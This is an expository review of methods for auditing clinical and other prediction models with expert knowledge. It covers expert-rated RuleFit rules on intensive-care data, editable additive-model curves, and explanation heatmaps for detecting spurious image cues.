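With $\lambda=0$ the experts have no influence, and with a very large $\lambda$ only rules without any gap survive. If the experts were unanimous about a rule, $\sigma_k$ would be zero and the penalty infinite. For their soft version Gennatas and colleagues used a milder penalty,

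$$\lambda\sum_k\left(1+\gamma\frac{|\Delta_k|}{\sigma_k+4\sigma_{\max}}\right)a_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest spread for any rule and $\gamma$ sets how much extra a disputed rule pays. The denominator always lies between $4\sigma_{\max}$ and $5\sigma_{\max}$, so disagreement among the experts can reduce the extra penalty by at most a fifth. The squared weights mean that rules shrink without disappearing.

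### Two defects in an intensive-care database

The first study used MIMIC-II, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. Gennatas and colleagues used 17 inputs, such as age, heart rate and blood tests, to predict death in hospital across 24,508 cases. RuleFit kept 126 rules with three to five inputs each. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco rated all of the rules, which took 41 minutes on average. Their ratings generally matched the records: when the team sorted the rules into five groups by perceived risk, the average death rate rose from each group to the next. The team then looked at the rules on which the clinicians and the records disagreed most, taking the top 5% in each direction.

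One of these rules described patients with a very low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a fast pulse and fairly normal kidney and oxygen values. The clinicians ranked these patients' risk 43 places higher than their rank by death rate. Such a low coma score normally means that a patient hardly responds to anything and is gravely ill. But staff cannot assess the responses of intubated patients, who breathe through a tube in the windpipe, and the database gave them all the lowest possible score. The database's maintainers confirmed this to the team.

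MIMIC-II did not record which patients had a breathing tube, so the team took this information from a later release, MIMIC-III. The death rate was 28% among the 1,236 patients with a score below 8 and no tube, and 19% among the 6,493 intubated patients. If all the intubated patients were given the lowest score, they made up 84% of the low-score group and lowered its death rate to about 20%. The clinicians had estimated the risk for a patient in a coma, but most patients with that score had never been properly assessed.

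The other discovery concerned the oxygen ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A high ratio is a good sign, so clinicians ranked two groups with high ratios as low risk. More of these patients had died than that ranking implied.

The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the missing values were filled in with the mean, 332.6. The two disputed rules applied to ratios above 342.31 and above 336.67, both just above that mean, so only patients with a real measurement could match them. Doctors mostly measured the ratio in sicker patients. About 60% of the patients with a measurement were on a breathing tube, compared with about 6% of those without one. A high ratio in this dataset was therefore partly a sign that the patient was on a breathing tube.

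The team split the patients with a ratio above 336.67 accordingly. Of those without a tube 4.6% died, in line with the clinicians' estimate, and of those with a tube 13% died. With about 60% of the group on a tube, the overall rate is

$$0.6\times0.13+0.4\times0.046\approx0.10,$$

which is the death rate recorded for one of the two rules.

Ranking the inputs by importance would not have revealed this problem, because the oxygen ratio was the most important input both in a model that predicted deaths and in one that predicted the clinicians' answers. It served as a substitute for intubation in the first model and as a measure of lung function in the second. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who had earlier found the problem with filled-in oxygen ratios, with telling them about it, so the gap between the rankings was not the only clue.

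Dropping the disputed rules may not stop a model from using intubation status. In MIMIC-III, the other inputs predicted which patients were intubated with 97% accuracy, so the remaining rules may carry much of the same information.

### Why same-source data reject the experts' corrections

Gennatas and colleagues trained on 70% of the MIMIC-II cases and tested on three sets of patients. The first was the remaining 30%. The second was the MIMIC-II patients again, with their values taken from MIMIC-III, whose maintainers had rebuilt the tables, which changed some inputs, including heart rates. The third was new patients from 2008 to 2012, after the hospital had switched record-keeping software.

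The team sorted the rules into five bins by the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, and removed the bins one at a time, starting with the most disputed. This lowered the AUC on the held-out MIMIC-II patients but at first raised it on the recoded data and the later patients. When only the 53 least disputed rules remained, performance fell there too, because a model with so few rules was too simple.

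With the experts' answers, the model also needed less training data. In tests on MIMIC-III, models restricted to the two least disputed bins levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. With 6,400 training patients, the restricted models still had a significantly higher AUC ($p\approx0.001$), but this comparison used ten subsamples from one hospital, so the $p$-value is little guide to other hospitals. The advantage disappeared when the team both trained and tested on MIMIC-III, as expected if the experts' answers help mainly when the data change between training and use.

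This makes it hard to choose $\lambda$, or the number of rules to drop. Developers usually choose such settings by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly hold back part of the training data, train on the rest, and keep the setting that best predicts the held-back part. Gennatas and colleagues point out that, given enough data, this procedure will select $\lambda=0$, which leaves the experts' answers unused. A lowest-possible coma score predicts death in the same misleading way in both parts of the data. RuleFit has already fitted its weights to that pattern, and any penalty moves them away from the best fit. With few training cases, a positive $\lambda$ may predict better, but perhaps only because smaller weights reduce overfitting, which could happen even if the experts' answers were random.

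A developer who rejects any change that lowers held-out accuracy would therefore reject a justified correction. Gennatas and colleagues recommend using separate data for training, choosing the penalty and final testing, ideally from different institutions. Data from another hospital help only if they don't have the same defect.

### A trial with ventilated children

Digitale and colleagues used data on 1,092 children from two children's intensive-care units in the same academic health system. Every four hours, the model predicted whether a child would be off the ventilator 12 hours later and would not need a breathing tube again within 48 hours. The team trained the model on the earliest 80% of the first unit's data, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the second unit's data.

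RuleFit selected 46 of 96 rules. The 25 clinicians who rated them included senior doctors, trainee specialists, nurses and respiratory therapists. Half finished within 20 minutes. Their average answers accounted for 66% of the variation in the recorded success rates ($R^2=0.66$). The team then either dropped between one and 11 of the most disputed rules or applied a soft penalty, and refitted the weights.

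| Version | Internal AUC | External AUC | 95% interval for the external change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 | |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 | 0.796 | −0.002 to 0.011 |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.001 to 0.011 |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.002 to 0.013 |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.0004 to 0.012 |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 | −0.0004 to 0.012 |
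| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 | −0.002 to 0.011 |

The best version dropped three rules. Its internal AUC fell by 0.003, which was not statistically significant, and its external AUC rose by 0.007, which was significant. When seven or more rules were dropped, the internal loss became significant and the external gain was no longer significant. The Boston data showed a similar pattern, including the losses from dropping too many rules.

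Digitale and colleagues describe the gains as small and unlikely to matter clinically, presumably because the patients in the two units did not differ much. They had no third dataset for choosing among their seven versions, so they reported all of them. The best version's score is probably a little too high, since it is the highest of several on the same test set.

Another reason to be careful about crediting the experts is that part of the gain may come from refitting the weights. The original model used LASSO, but the team refitted the weights with a squared penalty, and their main comparison has no version that keeps all 46 rules and refits them this way. A version without three randomly chosen rules would also have been a useful control.

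The team also reports that the drop in AUC from the first unit to the second shrank from 0.026 to between 0.013 and 0.017. This can be misleading, because a model can also shrink the drop by scoring lower on the first unit. For the version with 11 rules removed, a lower score on the first unit accounts for about two thirds of the reduction.

### A review that keeps rules that predict well

Expert review can also raise accuracy on same-source data, depending on which rules it removes. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an alarm that uses second-by-second vital signs to warn intensive-care staff in Guangzhou, China, of dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen within the next three hours. The team extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. LASSO reduced these to 389 rules,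 and expert review then reduced them to 180.

On test patients from the same hospital, the F1 score rose from 0.48 for the forest to 0.52 after LASSO and 0.56 after the experts' changes. On MIMIC-III, the final system scored 0.53, while the forest scored 0.46 with its default alarm threshold and 0.48 with a threshold tuned for F1.

Three clinicians had scored each rule from 1 (poor agreement with medical knowledge) to 3 (strong agreement). The team dropped a rule if its average score was 1, which required the lowest mark from all three, and if its accuracy was also in the bottom third. An implausible rule that predicted well stayed in the model. The asthma rule would have survived this review, because it improved predictions on the data at hand. A review of this kind mainly removes noise, so a higher score on same-source data is no surprise. (The criterion can have removed at most 130 or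 so of the 389 rules, so other exclusions must account for the rest of the 209 that disappeared. The paper mentions one, for rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell.)

Next, 15 experts examined the cases in which each remaining rule had raised an alarm and changed the rule's conditions. A computer search then reset the thresholds. The experts saw the training data but not the test patients, whereas the clinicians in the Boston study gave their ratings blind. The external comparison tested the finished system against the original forest, so it combines the experts' effect with the effects of LASSO and the new thresholds. The finished system also gave less warning, a median of 20 minutes before the event, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for the forest at the two thresholds above.

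### When the experts are wrong

EAML treats the experts' ranking as the standard, and experts make mistakes. In the Boston study, the clinicians underestimated the risk from high levels of urea and bilirubin in the blood, which can indicate failing kidneys and liver. Earlier research had linked both to higher mortality, so here the records were probably right.

Gennatas and colleagues also concluded that the clinicians overestimated the danger of old age. Two disputed rules described patients of about 74 and over with good coma scores and normal kidney function, and the clinicians ranked these groups 48 and 44 places higher for risk than they ranked by death rate. This conclusion is less secure, because the median oxygen ratio in both groups was 332.6, exactly the filled-in value. Many of these patients had therefore probably never had the measurement and were not on a breathing tube, which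 may partly explain their low death rate. Doctors may also send only the fitter of their very old patients to intensive care.

The children's study has a clearer case of misunderstanding. In the most disputed group, every child had been on the ventilator for 12 hours. In the training data, no prediction window in this group led to successful removal of the tube, yet the experts rated the children's chances as better than average. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the experts imagined children whom doctors considered ready after only 12 hours, and who therefore had fairly healthy lungs. The figure meant only that 12 hours had passed. But the experts may not have been entirely wrong, because the group's success rate was 0.2 in the internal test set and 0.4 in the second unit.

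The experts were too pessimistic about two groups of children, who spent a median of 612 and 412 hours on the ventilator. They ranked these groups 18 and 15 places lower than they were in the ranking based on the records. Digitale and colleagues say the experts may have given too much weight to time on the ventilator, since most children eventually come off it.

Experts seem to find writing rules harder than rating them. For *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2024), an expert listed the conditions under which cancer patients would need an unplanned hospital visit. When applied to symptom diaries that 214 patients had kept on a smartphone app, the list caught none of the 54 visits. A rule learner did slightly better, catching six of 32 critical diary entries from test patients, with 122 false alarms. Two oncologists then reviewed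 seven learned rules and found six of them reasonable and useful. They also suggested improvements, such as an additional symptom or a blood test before the alarm.

That result supports asking experts to review rules, but it also shows that a favorable review proves little. The experts found nearly all the rules sensible, even though only about 5% of the alarms on test patients were correct. They had seen the predictions and some performance figures before the review. Blind ratings, as in EAML, make it harder for experts to invent a justification afterwards.

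Experts also use information that the dataset lacks. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination (2025)* describes a test of rules that researchers based on a radiologist's knowledge. The rules matched the radiologist's diagnoses in 18 of 30 cases, and the other 12 depended on features beyond the 11 the researchers had recorded. Similarly, a clinician who rates a group of patients from a few summary figures may imagine patients who differ from the real ones in ways those figures don't show.

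Errors that all the experts share are harder to find, because dividing by the spread gives unanimous opinions the most weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency (2018)* uses consistent expert decisions to supply missing labels, and leaves for later work the risk that experts agree because they share a misconception. When the records contradict a shared misconception, EAML penalises a correct rule. A misconception that also appears in the records produces only a small gap, so nobody reviews the rule.

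The second possibility is a concern in the children's study. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to remove the tube, because the records cannot show whether an earlier attempt would have succeeded. Suppose clinicians habitually wait too long with a certain kind of patient. The recorded success rate for these children would be low, and clinicians with the same habit would also rate their chances as low, so the two rankings would agree.

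Experts can also miss a wrong condition when a rule combines it with sensible ones. If a rule covers young asthmatics with normal blood pressure, a doctor may reasonably rate the group as low-risk because of their age, and the death rate will also be low. An auditor could instead ask about two groups that differ only in asthma. Experts rate a group's overall risk, but a rule's weight reflects what it adds to the other rules in the model, so agreement about the group does not show that the weight is right.

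### Finding out what is at fault

A large gap is a reason to investigate. The easiest first step is to check the records for how many values of each input in the rule were missing and what replaced them. A threshold right next to the replacement value, or a group median exactly equal to it, is suspicious. Some measurements, such as the coma score, can't be taken for certain patients, and the people who maintain the database may know what code was entered instead.

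Recomputing the group's outcome rate on patients not used in training also takes little work. If the rate moves towards the experts' estimate, the rule may have depended on chance or on something peculiar to the training data. For example, the success rate for children with 12 hours on the ventilator went from zero to 0.2 and 0.4. A small group can easily have a rate of zero by chance.

If the gap persists, the auditor can split the group by treatment, by ward or by whether a test took place. In Boston, the death rate among patients with a high oxygen ratio and no breathing tube matched the clinicians' estimate, which suggested that intubation was the hidden factor. Adding such a factor to the data, or correcting the code, is better than dropping the rule. The oxygen ratio is medically informative, and a model with intubation among its inputs could use it properly.

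If the gap persists in clean records, within the split groups and at other hospitals, the experts may be wrong. The auditor can then ask them which figure determined their answer, and ask the question again in clearer words (for instance, "still on the ventilator after 12 hours"). Outside evidence can settle some cases, as the earlier research on urea and bilirubin did. For the older patients in Boston, a sensible next step would be to compare those with and without a breathing tube.

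The automatic versions of EAML, hard and soft, skip this diagnosis and treat every gap as a fault in the rule. They therefore penalise the urea rules, where the clinicians were probably wrong, as well as the coma-score rule, where the database was wrong. The penalty helps on new data if defects in the records do more harm there than the experts' errors. A list of 126 rules, or 46, is short enough for a team to investigate the most disputed ones individually before deciding what to change.

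## Reading and editing the curves of an additive model

A patient can match many overlapping rules in a RuleFit model, so the effect of one input, such as age, is spread across the list of rules. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the curves' values to make a prediction, so an expert can look at an input's curve and judge whether its shape makes sense.

### How to read a curve

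For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability $p$, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

The left side is the log-odds of the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$. The last sum covers a few chosen pairs of inputs, each with a surface that one can draw as a heat map. The training program shifts every curve to average zero over the training cases, so a value above zero means more risk than average.

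In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the baseline log-odds are about −2.2, a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If all the other terms are zero, an 86-year-old with that temperature has a total of at least about −0.85, and the risk is at least $1/(1+e^{0.85})$, or about 30%.

Most of the studies below use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model whose curves are built from small decision trees. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes how an EBM is trained. The program starts from a constant prediction, fits a small tree to the errors using a single input, adds a small fraction of that tree to the model, and moves on to the next input. After up to several thousand rounds, it sums the trees for each input into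 one stepped curve, which is a lookup table with one number per range of input values. It then finds the pairs of inputs that best explain the remaining errors and trains a surface for each pair.

### The 2015 study

Caruana and colleagues tried additive models on the old pneumonia data and on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For readmission they had 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients from the following year, and 3,956 inputs. They report these AUCs:

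| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On these two tasks, the readable additive model performed almost as well as the forests and boosted trees. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the paper reports that the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would make them about as good as the additive model.

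The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 pair surfaces, few enough for a person to look at them all. Besides the asthma rule, it contained two similar rules that the original project had not noticed, which lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) report in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that chest pain lowers the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. Earlier and more aggressive care probably explains all three reductions.

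The age curve was also odd, with jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. The team suggested that retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the jump at 67. The jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of the sample. The drop after 100 is based on very few patients and is probably not real.

The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to review in this way. The team instead sorted the terms by how much they contributed to one patient's risk. That explains individual predictions well, but a wrong curve that matters for few patients could easily go unnoticed. Pair surfaces can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that their contours are often too irregular to compare with what an expert knows, and restricts each surface to a single smooth hill. On six benchmarks, this simpler model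 was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

### What a wrong rule looks like

A jump at a round number often marks a treatment threshold. Lengerich and colleagues explain this with a model in which untreated risk rises smoothly with some blood value and doctors treat everyone above a fixed level. If that level is too high, recorded risk rises until the threshold and then drops abruptly. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop becomes a hump. In the pneumonia data, risk rises sharply when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. In recent intensive-care records from Boston, risk peaks at moderately high levels of creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, and falls at very high levels. Use of continuous dialysis increases sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL.

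The team also automated the search. For each step in a curve $f$, a program draws a straight line across the step to get a smoother curve $\tilde f$, and computes

$$T=\ell(f)-\ell(\tilde f),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the recorded outcomes. A large $T$ suggests that the jump is in the data. Another test looks for places where a curve changes direction. It considers only peaks, because a valley usually just marks the healthy range.

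Missing data leave a different trace. In the Boston database, filling in missing oxygen ratios with the average produces a sharp dip in the risk curve at that value. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* that the dip barely hurts accuracy, since most patients at that value are the healthier ones whom nobody measured. The dip endangers the few patients with a real measurement near the average. Chen and colleagues wrote a detector that checks whether the step containing an input's average is unusually spiky compared with all other steps, and it flagged four of 13 inputs. The detector needs a model that can show spikes. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that an additive model with smooth curves missed the dip and instead underestimated the risk over a wide range around it.

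In the pneumonia data, heart rate is recorded as zero for 91% of patients, because staff did not note normal values, and no patient has a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The model adds 0.22 to the risk score throughout that range, because the nearest recorded rates on either side are dangerously slow or dangerously fast. A test set from the same source cannot reveal this error, because it has no patients in that range. If another hospital entered a healthy heart rate of 70, the model would raise that patient's risk score.

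Curves also go wrong where there are few cases. Hsiao and colleagues studied lateral spreading, in which wet ground slides sideways during an earthquake, at 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but their curve turned downwards for groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had spread at two of them. They suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, protected the other 19.

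### Editing a curve

Since a curve is a lookup table, an expert can correct it by changing numbers, without retraining the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a browser tool for making these edits. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it to the level of its neighbour, draw a straight line across it, set it to zero, or force it to rise or fall steadily. To force a rise, the tool finds the rising curve closest to the old one, giving more weight to steps with more patients. It also shows accuracy for all patients and for those in the selected range, and logs every edit.

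With a physician's advice, the team edited the pneumonia model. They raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients, smoothed the jump at 86, and set the asthma curve to zero. The edit for patients over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool held 5,000 training patients, so the drop amounts to two people, both survivors whom the edited model predicted would die. Only 28 of the 5,000 were in the affected age range, so even an edit that made the model wrong about all of them could have lowered accuracy by at most 0.0056. The small loss is therefore little evidence of whether the edit was right.

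Larger edits can reduce accuracy more. Hsiao and colleagues replaced the implausible parts of their curves with steadily rising or falling ones and adjusted the pair surfaces to match. This lowered accuracy by 4–5%, which they consider acceptable. But their test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, and both sets lacked the same information about the soil, so the test cannot show whether the edited model would do better in the next earthquake.

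Editing a curve can't fix every fault. For the heart-rate gap, Chen and colleagues lowered the curve to the level of the patients coded as zero. But at the dip in the oxygen curve, patients with a real measurement and patients with a filled-in one share the same value, and no single curve height is right for both groups. The remedy is to give missing values their own code and retrain the model.

Edits also depend on what the editor wants from the model. A physician editing a sepsis model for children raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings. Many of these readings were probably measurement errors, but a false alarm is safer than a missed case. In a trial of GAM Changer with seven data scientists, a loan model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five participants found this plausible, since such people have little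 experience with loans. Two of the five changed the curve anyway, one because a model should not penalize people for having no debt. One participant worried that anyone could now write any relationship they liked into a model.

*ParamBoost* (2026) lets developers build in expert knowledge during training by requiring that a curve only rise, only fall or bend in only one direction. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate model first, then adding or removing terms on an expert's advice, even if accuracy drops.

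### Choosing among equally accurate models

GAM Changer does not guarantee that an edited model still fits the data. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, let experts choose from the Rashomon set instead, for example from all models whose training loss is within 1% of the lowest. Let $\omega$ be the list of all the step heights in a model. For a fixed set of steps, the good models form a rounded region around the best one, which the team approximates by an ellipsoid:

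$$(\omega-\omega_c)^\top Q\,(\omega-\omega_c)\le 1.$$

Here $\omega_c$ is the centre of the ellipsoid and the matrix $Q$ sets its shape. When an expert draws a curve, the program finds which model in the ellipsoid is closest to that curve.

In a diabetes dataset, the curve for blood pressure had a jump near 60. The program took 0.04 seconds to find a good model whose curve only fell. Two hand-drawn curves without the jump were outside the set of good models, and the closest models in the set kept a small jump.

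Sampling from the set also shows how firmly the data support a feature. The dip in the oxygen curve appeared in 7,012 of 10,000 sampled models, and in some of the others the curve jumped upwards at the same place. The step in question held only about 0.01% of the patients, so its height hardly affected the loss. (That is hard to reconcile with a dip caused by filled-in values, which more than half of the patients share. Perhaps the two analyses divided the range differently.)

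The method works well for details that the data do not determine. It is less suited to a rule like the asthma rule, which the recorded outcomes support, because the correct curve may fit the data too poorly to be in the set.

### Correlated inputs

If two inputs carry similar information, the data do not determine how to divide an effect between them. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show why. Suppose that some function $h_1(x_1)$ is nearly equal to another function $h_2(x_2)$ in the data. Then for any number $\Delta$,

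$$f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)\approx[f_1(x_1)+\Delta h_1(x_1)]+[f_2(x_2)-\Delta h_2(x_2)].$$

The predictions barely change, but the two curves can look completely different.

A rule is hard to delete when correlated features share its effect. If asthma and wheezing always occurred together and each lowered the risk score by 0.1, deleting the asthma curve would remove only half of the effect. Retraining without asthma would be worse, because the wheezing curve would then lower the score by the full 0.2.

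Chang and colleagues predicted reoffending from records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their explainable boosting machine (EBM) showed a clear effect of race. A variant that favoured the strongest inputs showed almost none, although its overall loss was less than 0.5% higher. Its curves looked unbiased, but the other inputs may have carried the information about race. Removing race from the EBM raised overall loss by only 0.1% but raised the loss for Asian defendants by 6%, though the second figure is rough because there were only 31 of them.

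An ordinary EBM trains on one input at a time, in rotation, which tends to spread an effect over all the inputs that carry it. An expert can then see the effect in several curves and edit them together. GAM Changer helps by listing the inputs on which the affected patients differ most from the rest. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) instead proposes penalising curves with correlated values during training. Zhang and colleagues object that if two inputs are identical, the penalised model will pick one arbitrarily. They would rather show experts several good models than one.

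### Odd curves that are true

A curve that looks strange may still be accurate. In the Boston data, patients with extremely high blood sodium die less often than patients with moderately high sodium. This holds in all three versions of the database, which span three decades. The treatment records show that staff give more water and electrolytes to patients whose sodium is above 150 mEq/L. Testing the model on later patients would only confirm the curve.

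Like the asthma rule, this curve works for forecasting deaths under current care but could misdirect treatment. Even in a model that guides treatment, an odd curve is worth investigating before anyone flattens it. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that dialysis might also help patients with moderate creatinine levels, because risk falls at very high levels, though they say that only prospective studies can establish this.

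The editor must also choose a new value for the asthma curve, and the data do not contain the right one. Setting the curve to zero gives asthmatics an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, since the risk without special care is probably higher, but the records cannot show how much higher.

### Images and text

An expert would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel, so additive models need inputs that people understand. Developers can sometimes create such inputs. In the children's sepsis model, 83 of the 90 inputs record whether a word such as "fever" or "fall" appears in the description of the patient's complaint.

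Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, did the same to detect overshooting tops in satellite images. These are domes of cloud that often accompany severe weather. Forecasters recognise them partly by their bumpy texture, so the team measured texture by how often different shades of grey occur next to each other. They trained an EBM on this and other simple measurements, then adjusted a few curves to match how experts identify the domes.

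The finished model was less accurate than more complex ones, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that some tasks are too complex for a readable model. Their approach also requires developers to know in advance which measurements matter. Developers who don't know this usually train a neural network on the raw pixels, and an auditor then has to work out which parts of the image it uses.

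## Using explanation maps to find unexpected cues in images

Feature attribution scores each pixel in an image by its influence on a single prediction, and an auditor can view the scores as a heatmap over the image. If a pneumonia detector's heatmap is bright at the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, the auditor has reason to check whether the detector relies on the marker.

### From one heatmap to a whole dataset

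Attribution methods define influence in different ways. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, instead divides up the output itself. It starts with the network's score for a class and works backwards through the layers. The share $R_j$ of each neuron goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

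$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

If a neuron has a share of 12 and its three inputs contributed 1, 2 and 3, those inputs receive shares of 2, 4 and 6. The pixels' final scores add up to the class score.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used such maps to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image. Both recognised horses very accurately in the test set. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag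 naming their source.

The team edited pictures to confirm that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to horse.

Going through maps one at a time is slow, and the maps of images without the cue may look perfectly sensible. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), from the same paper, sorts the maps before anyone looks at them:

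1. A program computes a relevance map for every image of interest, for example all the horse pictures.
2. It shrinks the maps to one small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes it statistically easier.
3. It groups similar maps by spectral clustering. A common version scores the similarity of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ as $s_{ij}=\exp(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ and collects the scores in a matrix $S$. It then describes each map by a few coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors of $I-D^{-1}S$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $D$ holds each map's total similarity to the others.
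4. It looks for a jump between successive eigenvalues. If the maps fell into $k$ completely separate groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the $k$-th suggests $k$ strategies.
5. A person looks at the images and maps in each cluster and decides whether the strategy makes sense.

The horse pictures formed four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other. The team already knew about the tag, so this was mainly a check that the method works.

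Their aeroplane result is better evidence. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The team had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used this padding. The clusters revealed it, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

### A test with planted cues

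Success stories do not show how often maps miss a cue, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues themselves in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models estimated bone age from children's hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or distinguished ten dog breeds. In the training images of one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands, the team added a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or blurred the background.

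To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class the cue marked. They called a model flawed if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then tried three families of explanation. From the attribution family they chose plain gradients, two refinements of them (SmoothGrad and integrated gradients), and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes them back through the network. The second family, concept activation, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user picks. The user collects images that contain the concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. The method then computes how much the class score rises along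 that direction. The third family ranks training examples by how much the loss on a test image would change if each example had more weight in training.

For the heatmaps, the team measured visual similarity on a scale where identical maps score 1 and random images score close to 0. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays, with the three gradient methods shown as a range:

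| Maps compared | What a high value means | Tag: gradients | Tag: guided | Blur: gradients | Blur: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on images with the cue, and an ideal map of the cue | The maps show a known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Flawed and sound model, on images without the cue | The maps give no warning | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Flawed and sound model, on images with the cue | The maps raise false alarms | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

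A user who knew about the tag and looked at tagged images could see it in the maps. The blur hardly showed up even then. (An appendix table of what seems to be the same measure gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. On tagged hand X-rays, the sound model's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map of the tag. On dog images, plain gradients matched the tag better for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A bright tag in a map is therefore only a reason to test whether the model uses it, for example by cutting and pasting the tag, as in the horse experiment. Guided backpropagation showed the tag most clearly, but its maps changed little from one model to another. Earlier research had found that such methods are insensitive to a network's upper layers.

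The second row of the table simulates a user who does not know the cue and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The results are less decisive, because a similarity below 0.4 means that the two models' gradient maps did differ. But a real user has no sound model to compare with, and the paper does not report how much the maps of two sound models differ. The simulation is also pessimistic, because an ordinary test set contains the cue and a user who works through the whole set will see it. SpRAy, which the team did not test, is meant for this kind of search.

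Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it was less effective at detecting the blur. When the user tested only medically meaningful concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no significant difference between the flawed and the sound models. This does not prove that there was no difference, but the scores would have given the user no reason to look for a tag.

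Training-example rankings revealed the cue only if the user started from a test image that contained it. The top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. They also tended to belong to the same class as the test image. People usually take matching classes as a sign that a model is working well, so checking for a match made the flawed models look better.

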